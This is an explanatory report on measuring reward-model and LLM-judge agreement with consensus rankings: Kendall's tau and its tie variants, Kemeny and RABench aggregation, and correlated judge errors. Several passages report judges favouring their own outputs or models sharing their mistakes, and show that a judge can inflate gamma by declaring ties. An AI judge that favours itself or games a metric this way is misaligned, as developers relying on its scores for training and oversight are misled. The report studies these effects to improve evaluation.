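# Measuring how well a reward model's rankings agree with a consensus: Kendall's tau, top-k agreement, gap-weighted penalties and score matching

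## What is compared when a reward model is said to agree with a consensus?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores when they need more judgements than people could supply, especially in training. An LLM judge does similar work, but it is a general-purpose language model instructed to score, compare or rank responses.

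A reward model is of little use unless its judgements resemble those of the people, or the panel of other judges, it replaces. The usual test takes several responses to one prompt and measures how closely the model's scores agree with a consensus. Two sets of scores can put the same response first but differ about everything below it, or they can give the same order with quite different gaps between scores. Every measure of agreement detects some of these differences and misses others, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

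### Reward models and LLM judges

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark on which they tested more than a hundred reward models, describe the standard recipe. For each prompt an annotator (a person, an automatic check or another language model) picks the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

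P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. As the right-hand form shows, these probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw score of 3.0 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

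*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, calls these scalar reward models. It distinguishes them from generative reward models, which write a critique in words, and semi-scalar ones, which produce both a critique and a number. There is little difference between a generative reward model and an LLM judge. For example, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal text, lists ordinary language models with a judging prompt as one of its three families of reward models.

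Developers put the scores to several uses:

- In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier.
- In rejection sampling, the scores act as a filter on training data: developers sample many responses, rank them by score and build a dataset from the good ones.
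- Best-of-n selection leaves the policy as it is. The system samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Scores can also help to compare whole systems over many prompts, as in *DualEval* (2026), a method for evaluating language models that has reward models in its pipeline.

Best-of-n selection depends only on which response comes first, but in reinforcement learning the differences in score among responses to the same prompt drive the training, so errors further down the order can matter too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, argues that a judge can be adequate for benchmarking models across many prompts but poor at choosing among responses to one prompt.

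### Separate scores, pairwise choices and ranked lists

Judgements can be pointwise, pairwise or listwise (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs-as-Judges*). A pointwise judge scores each response on its own. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses. A listwise judge ranks all the responses together, sometimes with a score for each. Scalar reward models are pointwise. An LLM judge can work in any of the three ways, depending on its prompt.

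Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging need different numbers of model calls, which is one reason to choose one over another. For ten responses, pointwise scoring takes ten calls, comparing every pair takes 45, and listwise judging takes one long call. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, give these counts as a reason for making their own reward model listwise. The model's prompt requires a score from 1 to 5 for every response, then a full ranking that orders even responses with equal scores.

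In principle, sorting the scores gives a ranked list, and the list implies a choice for every pair. The scores can't be recovered from the list, because it doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. In practice, the conversions often fail for LLM judges. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4 and still not pick the 5 when it sees the two together. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no ranking fits them. The order of presentation can also affect a pairwise choice, so *LegalRewardBench* shows a generative judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and averages the results.

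Experiments that hold the model fixed show how much the form of the judgment matters. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal on 59.8% of the pairs. When it saw both responses and had to answer A, B or tie, it answered "tie" on 3.9%. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels had a preference, the direct choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the true difference was small to 94.1% when it was large. The set includes 500 very easy control pairs, which inflate the totals somewhat. In this setting, much of GPT-5's apparent inability to tell responses apart came from coarse scoring.

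In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Each item in their benchmark has a prompt and four responses in different styles, only one of which suits the prompt. The large model Qwen3-235B ordered 58.08% of pairs correctly when it scored responses separately and 69.77% when it ranked them as a list. But the ranked lists were less stable when Zhou and Li rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. All three wordings gave an identical order in 16.34% of cases with list ranking, compared with 40.01% with separate scoring.

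A single output can contain two different orders. In the example output that Yu and colleagues print, their model gives four responses scores of 1, 5, 2 and 4, but its ranked list places the response with score 1 above the one with score 2. Anyone measuring this model's agreement with a consensus therefore has to choose between the scores and the list, which disagree on one of the six pairs for this prompt.

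### Consensus, reversed pairs and pairwise accuracy

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) states the general problem. A reward model scores k responses to one prompt, and the order of those scores should match the human order. Here the reference order is the *consensus ranking*, which researchers derive from several human or model judges. The *consensus score* of a response is its reference quality value, such as an average rating. The difference between two responses' consensus scores is the *true score gap* of that pair. "True" is a convention, because the consensus can be wrong.

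A *reversed pair* is a pair of responses that the reward model puts in the opposite order to the consensus. Statisticians call it a discordant pair. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, so five responses make ten pairs. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the reward model orders as the consensus does:

pairwise accuracy = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

Many datasets contain only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. For these, pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts on which the chosen response scores higher. A model that assigned scores at random, without ties, would get about 50%. Pairwise accuracy is still a standard metric. *LegalRewardBench*, from October 2026, uses it as its primary metric, and *DualEval* uses it to compare two reward models against human votes. On 195 coding pairs, for example, a proprietary reward model matched the human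 winner 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%.

Ties complicate this fraction, and they can arise on either side. If the people were undecided, there is no right answer to match, and *DualEval* leaves such pairs out. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, researchers follow different conventions. Zhou and Li's formula requires the chosen response to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a miss. This can push a model's agreement below 50%. One small language model that scored responses separately reached 43.77% on their benchmark, probably partly because of ties, although the paper gives no tie rate. Landesberg reports two other versions for his GPT-5 judge in a best-of-four test. The judge agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs when ties were left out, and on 55.2% when each tie counted as half right.

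### Five responses and six models

This report uses one small example to show how all the measures differ. Five responses to one prompt, A to E, have consensus scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Two responses are very good and nearly equal, one is middling, and two are poor and nearly equal. Six imaginary reward models, P to U, score the same five responses. In the table, a tie counts as a miss.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Reversed pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
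|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | | |
| Model P | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | A–B | 9/10 |
| Model Q | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | B–C | 9/10 |
| Model R | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | D–E | 9/10 |
| Model S | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 3.00 | none | 10/10 |
| Model T | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | all ten | 0/10 |
| Model U | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | none (A–B and D–E tie) | 8/10 |

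P, Q and R use the same five values as the consensus, but each swaps the values of two neighbouring responses. Each therefore reverses one of the ten pairs, so all three have a pairwise accuracy of 90%. P swaps the top two responses, so best-of-n selection with P would return B instead of A, whose true score is only 0.2 points higher. R makes an error of the same size at the bottom, between two responses that nobody would select. Q ranks the best response correctly but places a middling response above a very good one. The true scores of those two differ by 1.6 points, eight times the gap in P's or R's error.

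S orders every pair correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect, but its scores span only 0.04 points, while the consensus scores span 3.6. If S were a Bradley–Terry model, its scores would give A a 51% chance of beating E. Some real LLM judges also bunch their scores together. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of LLM judges on research-level mathematics, judges built on Qwen3 models put most of their scores near 10 on a ten-point scale, while those built on GPT-OSS spread theirs out.

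T gives exactly the same five values as the consensus, but to the wrong responses, so the worst response scores highest. T is an extreme case, but Malik and colleagues built models somewhat like it by training on data with flipped preferences, because they wanted poor models as controls. U never reverses the consensus order, but it scores in whole numbers and so ties A with B and D with E. Its accuracy is 80% if ties count as misses, 90% if they count as half correct, and 100% if they are excluded. The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested had the same problem with ties on a larger scale, because it used only about 20 distinct values between 0 and 100.

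Four families of measures can describe these models, and Yu and colleagues combine all four in the reward that trains their own model. Rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau, summarizes the whole order in one number by comparing how many pairs are correctly ordered with how many are reversed. Top-k agreement measures how much the reward model's k best responses overlap with the consensus's k best, and ignores the order of the rest. A weighted reversed-pair penalty weights each reversed pair by its true score gap, so Q gets a larger penalty than P or R. Score-distribution matching compares the mean, spread or whole distribution of the predicted scores with that of the consensus scores.

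## Where does the consensus come from, and what does agreement with it show?

Different rules for combining the same judgements can produce different consensus rankings, so a reward model's agreement score can change even if its own rankings stay the same. The score also depends on who the judges were and whether their errors were independent of each other's and of the reward model's.

### Averages, majority votes and the Kemeny ranking

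The simplest rule is to average the ratings, which always produces an order and also supplies consensus scores. But averaging gives extra weight to judges who use the ends of the scale. Suppose two judges each give response X a 4 and response Y a 3, while a third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. The averages are 3 for X and 3.67 for Y, so Y comes first although two of the three judges preferred X.

Majority voting on pairs avoids this, because it counts only which response each judge prefers. Its weakness is that the majorities can be circular, just as one judge's pairwise choices can. Take three judges and three responses:

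- Judge 1: X, Y, Z
- Judge 2: Y, Z, X
- Judge 3: Z, X, Y

Judges 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, judges 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and judges 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each judge's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, handles cycles by choosing the order with the fewest disagreements. An order's total is the number of pairs of responses that each judge puts the other way round, added up over all the judges. In the example, each judge's own order has a total of 4 and the other three orders have 5, so three orders tie. Ties like this usually disappear when the majorities differ in size. If three judges say X, Y, Z, two say Y, Z, X and two say Z, X, Y, the majorities still form a cycle, but the order X, Y, Z has a total of 8 and every other order has at least 10. The Kemeny ranking is then X, Y, Z, which goes against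 only the narrowest majority, the 4–3 vote for Z over X.

Finding the consensus ranking can take a lot of computation because the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three responses to 3,628,800 for ten. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, but a computer can manage the short lists common in reward-model tests.

There is also a statistical argument for the Kemeny ranking. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, describe the Mallows model, in which one reference order θ exists and each judge reports a noisy version of it:

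P(judge reports order r) ∝ exp(−d(θ, r) / η)

Here d(θ, r) is the number of pairs that r reverses and η is the judge's noise level. If the judges are independent and equally noisy, the joint probability of their reports is proportional to exp(−(total reversed pairs) / η). The order that makes the reports most probable is therefore the one with the fewest reversed pairs in total, which is the Kemeny ranking. The argument depends on there being one true order and on the judges erring independently, but both assumptions often fail.

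Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several voting rules in *LLMs Judge Themselves*. Six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 series ranked one another's answers, and the researchers compared the combined ranking for each question with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers. On a general test set, Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) averaged 0.291 for the best single judge, 0.348 for the Borda count, which awards points by position, 0.362 for the Kemeny ranking and 0.370 for Dodgson's rule. Gao and colleagues favour Kemeny overall. Pooling six judges seems to have mattered more than the choice among these three rules, but a rule can also do harm, as instant-runoff voting averaged −0.237, worse than chance. The values are low partly because Chatbot Arena ranks models over many prompts, and a weaker model sometimes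 gives the better answer to a particular question.

### How RABench turns four judges into one ranking

RABench is the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built to test whether reward models can follow a stated principle, such as a preference for answers without jargon. Its consensus comes from a different algorithm:

1. Ten language models answer a prompt, each with an instruction to follow the principle.
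2. Four LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) give every response a score from 1 to 5 and rank all the responses.
3. The algorithm takes one judge's ranking and finds the longest run of responses, skipping some if necessary, whose order at least K judges support. The paper's example is K = 3.
4. It repeats this for the other judges' rankings and keeps the longest run of all.
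5. It appends the responses outside the run and assigns the scores.

Step 3 uses dynamic programming, which builds a long solution from stored shorter ones. The algorithm moves down the judge's list and records the longest acceptable run that ends at each response. It finds this run by trying to add the response to each run recorded earlier in the list, so it doesn't have to examine every possible subset.

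The following invented case has four responses and K = 3.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Judge's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | W, X, Y, Z |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Z, X, W, Y |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | X, Z, W, Y |
| Judge 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Z, X, W, Y |

We start with judge 1's list. W over X has three supporters, because judge 1 scores W higher, judges 2 and 4 score the two responses equally, and the published pseudocode counts an equal score as support. This is so even though three of the four judges rank X above W. All four judges support X over Y. Z can't be part of the run because too few judges score it below any of the others, so the run is W, X, Y.

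The algorithm then appends Z, following the order of the judge whose list supplied the run, and uses that judge's scores as the consensus scores. The result is W, X, Y, Z with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2. These are judge 1's ranking and scores unchanged, although the other three judges all scored Z above both W and Y.

The other lists also give runs of three, and the algorithm replaces a run only with a longer one, so the outcome depends on which judge it processes first. If it starts with judge 2, the run is Z, W, Y and the consensus becomes Z, W, Y, X. This ranks X below Y, although all four judges scored X above Y. Judge 2's scores become the consensus scores, so the consensus scores contradict the consensus ranking. The four judges' rankings contain 24 pairwise judgements in total. The two possible Kemeny rankings (Z, X, W, Y and X, Z, W, Y) each contradict 5 of these, and the two RABench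 results each contradict 11.

The copied scores matter for any measure that uses true score gaps. In RABench, a two-point "consensus" gap is the gap between one judge's scores, regardless of how the other three judges used the scale.

The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on which pairs at least K judges must support. The text requires this for every pair in the run, but the pseudocode tests only neighbouring responses. If K equals the number of judges, this makes no difference, because a judge who puts W no lower than X, and X no lower than Y, also puts W no lower than Y. With four judges and K = 3, however, a different judge can disagree with each neighbouring pair. Suppose the judges' rankings are W, X, Y, Z; Z, W, X, Y; Y, Z, W, X; and X, Y, Z, W. Three judges support W over X, three support X over Y and three support Y over Z, so the pseudocode accepts the whole run W, X, Y, Z,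 even though three judges put Z above W. The output does not show that the majority preferences form a cycle.

Judges who broadly agree will seldom produce cases as bad as these, and Yu and colleagues also had people check the results. Two annotators independently decided whether each ranking reflected the principle, and only rankings that both accepted went into the benchmark. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

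κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is what two people would reach if each accepted about 85% of the rankings at random. The 89% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the agreement is moderate as measured by kappa.

The check left 1,002 rankings containing 31,806 pairs, or about 32 pairs per ranking, which is roughly what eight or nine responses produce. Approving a list of that length is easier than producing one, and an annotator could easily overlook two swapped responses in the middle. The check probably removed most badly wrong rankings, but it is weaker evidence that neighbouring responses are in the right order. No human checked the roughly 4,000 rankings on which Yu and colleagues trained their own reward model.

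### When the judges take the test

Yu and colleagues later tested three of the four judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on RABench. These three had an advantage over models that had not served as judges. With K = 3, at least three of the four judges support each link in the agreed run, so the judges' average support for those links must be at least 75%. The judge whose list supplied the reference would match it closely if it gave the same answers again.

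The advantage wasn't decisive. GPT-4.1 had the highest pairwise accuracy of all the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind it. A cleaner test would compare each judge with a consensus built from the other three. Even that wouldn't make the comparison even, because Yu and colleagues' reward model learned from rankings made by a similar procedure.

A judge may also favour its own writing. RABench's responses came partly from GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, so some judges were scoring their own families. Gao and colleagues measured this bias in their experiment, where every model ranked all the answers, including its own. On the general test set, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.02, where 1 is best, while the other models gave it 3.93. Pooling with the Kemeny ranking almost removed the bias for Haiku, whose average rank was 3.98 with self-assessments and 4.02 without. It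 helped much less for the newest GPT-4o model, whose average rank was 2.40 with them and 2.71 without.

The problem extends beyond RABench. Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that several categories of RewardBench 2 take their reference labels from language models. The factuality labels, for example, are based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. Kohli used the original RewardBench instead, because his judges came from the same model families as the models that supplied the labels.

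### Mistakes that judges share

Leaving a judge out of its own reference doesn't help if the remaining judges make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by marking each judge right or wrong on every item and correlating the marks. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. The formula describes how much pooling reduces random error, but it doesn't mean two well-chosen judges could replace a panel of nine.

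Kohli applied it to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. They also studied a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for e-commerce, used 21 judge configurations.

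| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's main task shows how correlated errors weaken a consensus. Nine judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracies. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the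 correlation slightly.

Panels can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. But choosing judges from different companies is an unreliable way to get independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and his three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies.

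Better judges may share more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' GPT, Claude and Grok judges averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, and their majority vote reached only 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the average judge was right 71% of the time and the majority vote only 68%. Combining six leading judges with five weaker ones raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench 2 from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

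Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation among their ten small-model judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, a few percent of bad labels could account for a large part of its apparent errors.

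Shared mistakes also affect the score of the model under test. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine LLM judges to mark free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The answering models also took the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an independent measure of their accuracy. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked more of a small Qwen model's answers as correct (71%) than of Llama-3.1-70B's (67%), although the small model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

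Goel and colleagues studied models that answer questions, but the same problem could easily arise with a reward model built on a model related to one of the panel's judges. It would match the consensus even where the panel is wrong, so high agreement would partly reflect the models' shared origin.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

The Mallows model treats every departure from the reference order as noise, but people often disagree about responses because they want different things or because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items with several correct ratings. They find that such items affect which judge looks best and what researchers conclude about the systems it evaluates. The effect depends on the form raters fill in, the rule that combines their ratings and the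 agreement metric. Suppose a rater thinks a remark could fairly count as rude or as blunt but polite. A form that allows one answer records only one of these, and a judge that picks the other is marked wrong.

Disagreement among people also limits how well a model can agree with the consensus. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y. A model that always picks the more popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A majority vote of three random people will favour X with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If that vote is the reference, 65% is the highest expected accuracy for any model on pairs like this, unless it has learned something about those three raters. A pairwise accuracy of 65% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how divided the people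 were.

Such division can be common. In Kohli's main sample, which deliberately mixed clear and disputed items, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items.

A consensus can also hide which people disagree. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats the respondents in each country of an international survey as a group and compares ways to pool the groups' rewards. Averaging the rewards can mask the needs of particular groups. Taking the minimum protects the least satisfied group but leaves the others somewhat worse off, while taking the maximum may neglect groups whose preferences are poorly represented. A reward model that closely matches an averaged reference may therefore suit some groups badly. One way to address this is to use the full distribution of human answers as the reference instead of a single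 value.

Paying annotators for agreement can make a consensus look firmer than it is. Chen and colleagues note that such payments can lead people to suppress a view that they expect to be in the minority. They prove that honest reporting is still the best strategy when people rank items and are paid for each pair on which they match a colleague, provided that an honest comparison is more likely to match than not. The proof also assumes that nobody expects in advance that a particular item will be favoured. An annotator who knows that colleagues like long answers does not meet that assumption, and may earn more by ranking long answers higher too.

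### References that need no panel

Some tasks can be checked without relying on opinion. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. A panel's shared mistakes can't enter a reference made this way. Kohli's RewardBench experiment used fixed labels, and the nine-judge panel was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. The panel's shared mistakes were therefore still present when the reference didn't come from LLM judges.

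Where no such check exists, a small set of trusted human labels can show how far to rely on a panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using these labels to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share and choose a voting rule. They tested this procedure on eight sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, and it selected a plain majority vote every time.

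Verifiable correctness usually gives a coarser reference than a ranking. Suppose A and B in the five-response example were correct and C, D and E were wrong. Only the six pairs with one correct and one wrong response would have a reference order. Model P, which swaps A and B, and model R, which swaps D and E, would both score 100%. Model Q, which puts C above B, would get one of the six pairs wrong. The reference would detect Q's error, the most serious of the three, but it couldn't show which of two correct answers was clearer or more useful.

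## What does Kendall's tau measure, and what do ties do to it?

Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures the agreement between two orders on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It averages 0 when one of the orders is random. Tau uses the same pairs as pairwise accuracy, and without ties each can be calculated from the other. But LLM judges often give several responses the same score. Several versions of tau handle these ties, and they can give very different values for the same judge.

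### Counting pairs and swaps

Let C be the number of correctly ordered pairs and D the number of reversed pairs. With n responses and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the five-response example, models P, Q and R each have one reversed pair, so their tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Model S has a tau of 1 and model T has a tau of −1.

Without ties, every pair that isn't correct is reversed, so C + D is the total number of pairs. Putting this into the formula gives

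tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that the model ordered 90% of the pairs correctly, and a tau of 0 means 50%. Gao and colleagues found an average tau of 0.362 for the Kemeny ranking, which corresponds to about 68% of pairs ordered correctly if there were no ties.

Tau can also be understood in terms of swaps. The number of reversed pairs, D, is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring responses that turns the model's order into the consensus order. Each swap changes the order of exactly one pair, so it removes at most one reversed pair. As long as any reversed pair is left, some two neighbours are in the wrong order, and swapping them removes one. With five responses, each of these swaps raises tau by 0.2. A model that put the worst response, E, first and kept the others in order would be four swaps from the consensus, and its tau would be 0.2.

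Tau for five responses has only eleven possible values, so a figure for one prompt is very rough. This is one reason researchers average tau over many prompts.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho, from 1904, compares positions instead of pairs. If d is the difference between a response's positions in the two orders, and there are no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Models P, Q and R each move two responses by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because of the squaring, one response that is four places out adds as much to the sum as sixteen responses that are one place out. Rho and tau can therefore disagree about which of two models is better, as with these two orders:

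| Model's order, best first | Reversed pairs | Sum of d² | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| D, B, C, A, E | 5 | 18 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The model that puts E first has the higher tau, because the other four responses are in the right order relative to each other. It has the lower rho, because E alone contributes 16 of the 20 in the sum of squared rank differences. Which model is better depends on whether one gross misplacement is worse than two fairly large ones, which we can't determine from statistics.

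Rho is usually further from zero than tau on the same data, so a rho from one paper isn't comparable with a tau from another. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write scoring rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. They then compared how these rubrics and expert-written ones ranked eight responses to each of 700 queries. For their largest model, the average rho was 0.46 and the average tau, corrected for ties, was 0.37.

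### Three ways to count a tie

A pair can tie in the model's scores, in the consensus scores or in both. Let Tₘ be the number of pairs that tie only in the model's scores and T꜀ the number that tie only in the consensus scores. The three common measures have the same numerator but different denominators. The table gives their values for model U and for a second case with ties in the consensus.

| Measure | Formula | Model U | Right-or-wrong reference |
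|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T꜀)(C + D + Tₘ)) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model U orders eight of the ten pairs correctly and ties the other two. Tau-a, Kendall's original measure, counts each tie as zero and divides by all ten pairs, so U scores 0.8. Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed in 1954, drops the tied pairs and divides by the remaining eight, so U scores 1. Tau-b, Kendall's 1945 revision, divides by the square root of the number of pairs the model orders times the number the consensus orders. This gives U a score between the other two, 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89.

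If you double U's pairwise accuracy and subtract one, you get tau-a when ties count as half right and gamma when they are left out. For the GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's best-of-four test, this conversion gives about 0.10 on tau-a's scale and 0.35 on gamma's, while the average tau-b per prompt was 0.26. The judge could seem almost useless or moderately good, depending on which of the three figures a reader saw.

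The last column of the table covers ties in the consensus, using the earlier right-or-wrong reference in which A and B are correct and C, D and E are wrong. A model that ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E puts every correct response above every wrong one. It therefore orders six pairs correctly, but it also orders the four pairs that the reference leaves tied. Its tau-b is 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.77, the highest possible for a model that gives five different scores. Tau-b reaches 1 only if the model also ties A with B and gives C, D and E a single score. On tasks with verifiable answers, a tau-b well below 1 may therefore come from ties in the reference rather than from any error by the reward model.

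### Why judges tie, and when tying pays

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can't avoid ties when it scores more than five responses. With eight responses, at least three pairs must tie. If scores were drawn uniformly at random, one pair in five would tie on average. Real judges use some scores more than others, which makes ties more likely. If half the responses got a 4, 30% got a 5 and 20% got a 3, about 38% of pairs would tie.

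A finer scale doesn't reduce ties if the judge uses only a few of its values. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but tied 66.5% of pairs in the best-of-four test, while the reference scores tied 16.1%.

Judges sometimes tie responses that are not nearly equal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored machine-made transcriptions of tables. On two datasets, it tied 49.1% and 37.5% of the pairs whose outputs were different. Among pairs that differed by more than 0.05 on a standard measure of table accuracy, it still tied 42.2% and 23.6%. When the judge chose the best of eight transcriptions, its average advantage over random choice depended on how ties were broken. The advantage was 0.0027 if the earliest of the top-scoring candidates won, −0.0003 if the latest won and 0.0045 if the winner was picked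 at random. With only 40 tables, none of these advantages differed reliably from zero.

The version of tau determines whether a judge can raise its expected score by declaring a tie. Suppose the consensus has no ties, and the judge would order a given pair correctly with probability p. Ordering the pair adds 2p − 1 to C − D on average, and a tie adds nothing. Tau-a has a fixed denominator, so ordering the pair raises the expected score whenever p is above 50%.

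Under gamma, a tie also removes the pair from the denominator, so tying helps whenever p is lower than the judge's accuracy on the other pairs it decides. A judge that is right on 90% of its decided pairs would improve its gamma by tying every pair on which it had less than a 90% chance of being right. For tau-b, the break-even point is about halfway between 50% and the judge's accuracy, or 70% for this judge, if the list is long.

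The incentive can reward a judge that makes few distinctions. A judge that gave E a low score and A, B, C and D the same high score would order four pairs correctly and tie the other six. Its gamma would be a perfect 1, even though it could only reject the worst response and couldn't help choose among the other four. Its tau-b would be 0.63 and its tau-a 0.4.

### What happened in machine translation

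Machine translation researchers faced this problem before LLM judges were common. They check automatic translation metrics against human ratings, much as others check reward models against a consensus. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reviews how the field's annual metrics competition had used tau. The organizers had changed their treatment of ties several times, with large effects.

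Experts rated the translations by marking errors, and 53% of the English–German pairs had equal human ratings, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Metric-X, which outputs decimal scores, gave equal scores to only 0.7% of these pairs, while a metric that prompted GPT-4 for a score did so for 69.6%.

One rule, which the competition introduced in 2010 and used for several years, left out human ties and treated a metric's tie as a reversed pair:

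(C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ)

Model U would get 0.6 under this rule. The GPT-4 metric came 15th of 18 under this rule but first under tau-b. Breaking a metric's ties at random could also raise its score. When Deutsch and colleagues did this to all the ties of another metric, MaTESe, its score rose from −0.46 to about 0.15, although the random choices contained no information about quality.

Tau-b is also flawed because it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. The calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and in practice researchers dropped those sentences from the average. MaTESe came second under tau-b with an average of 0.281 over only 773 sentences, while Metric-X had a lower average over 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

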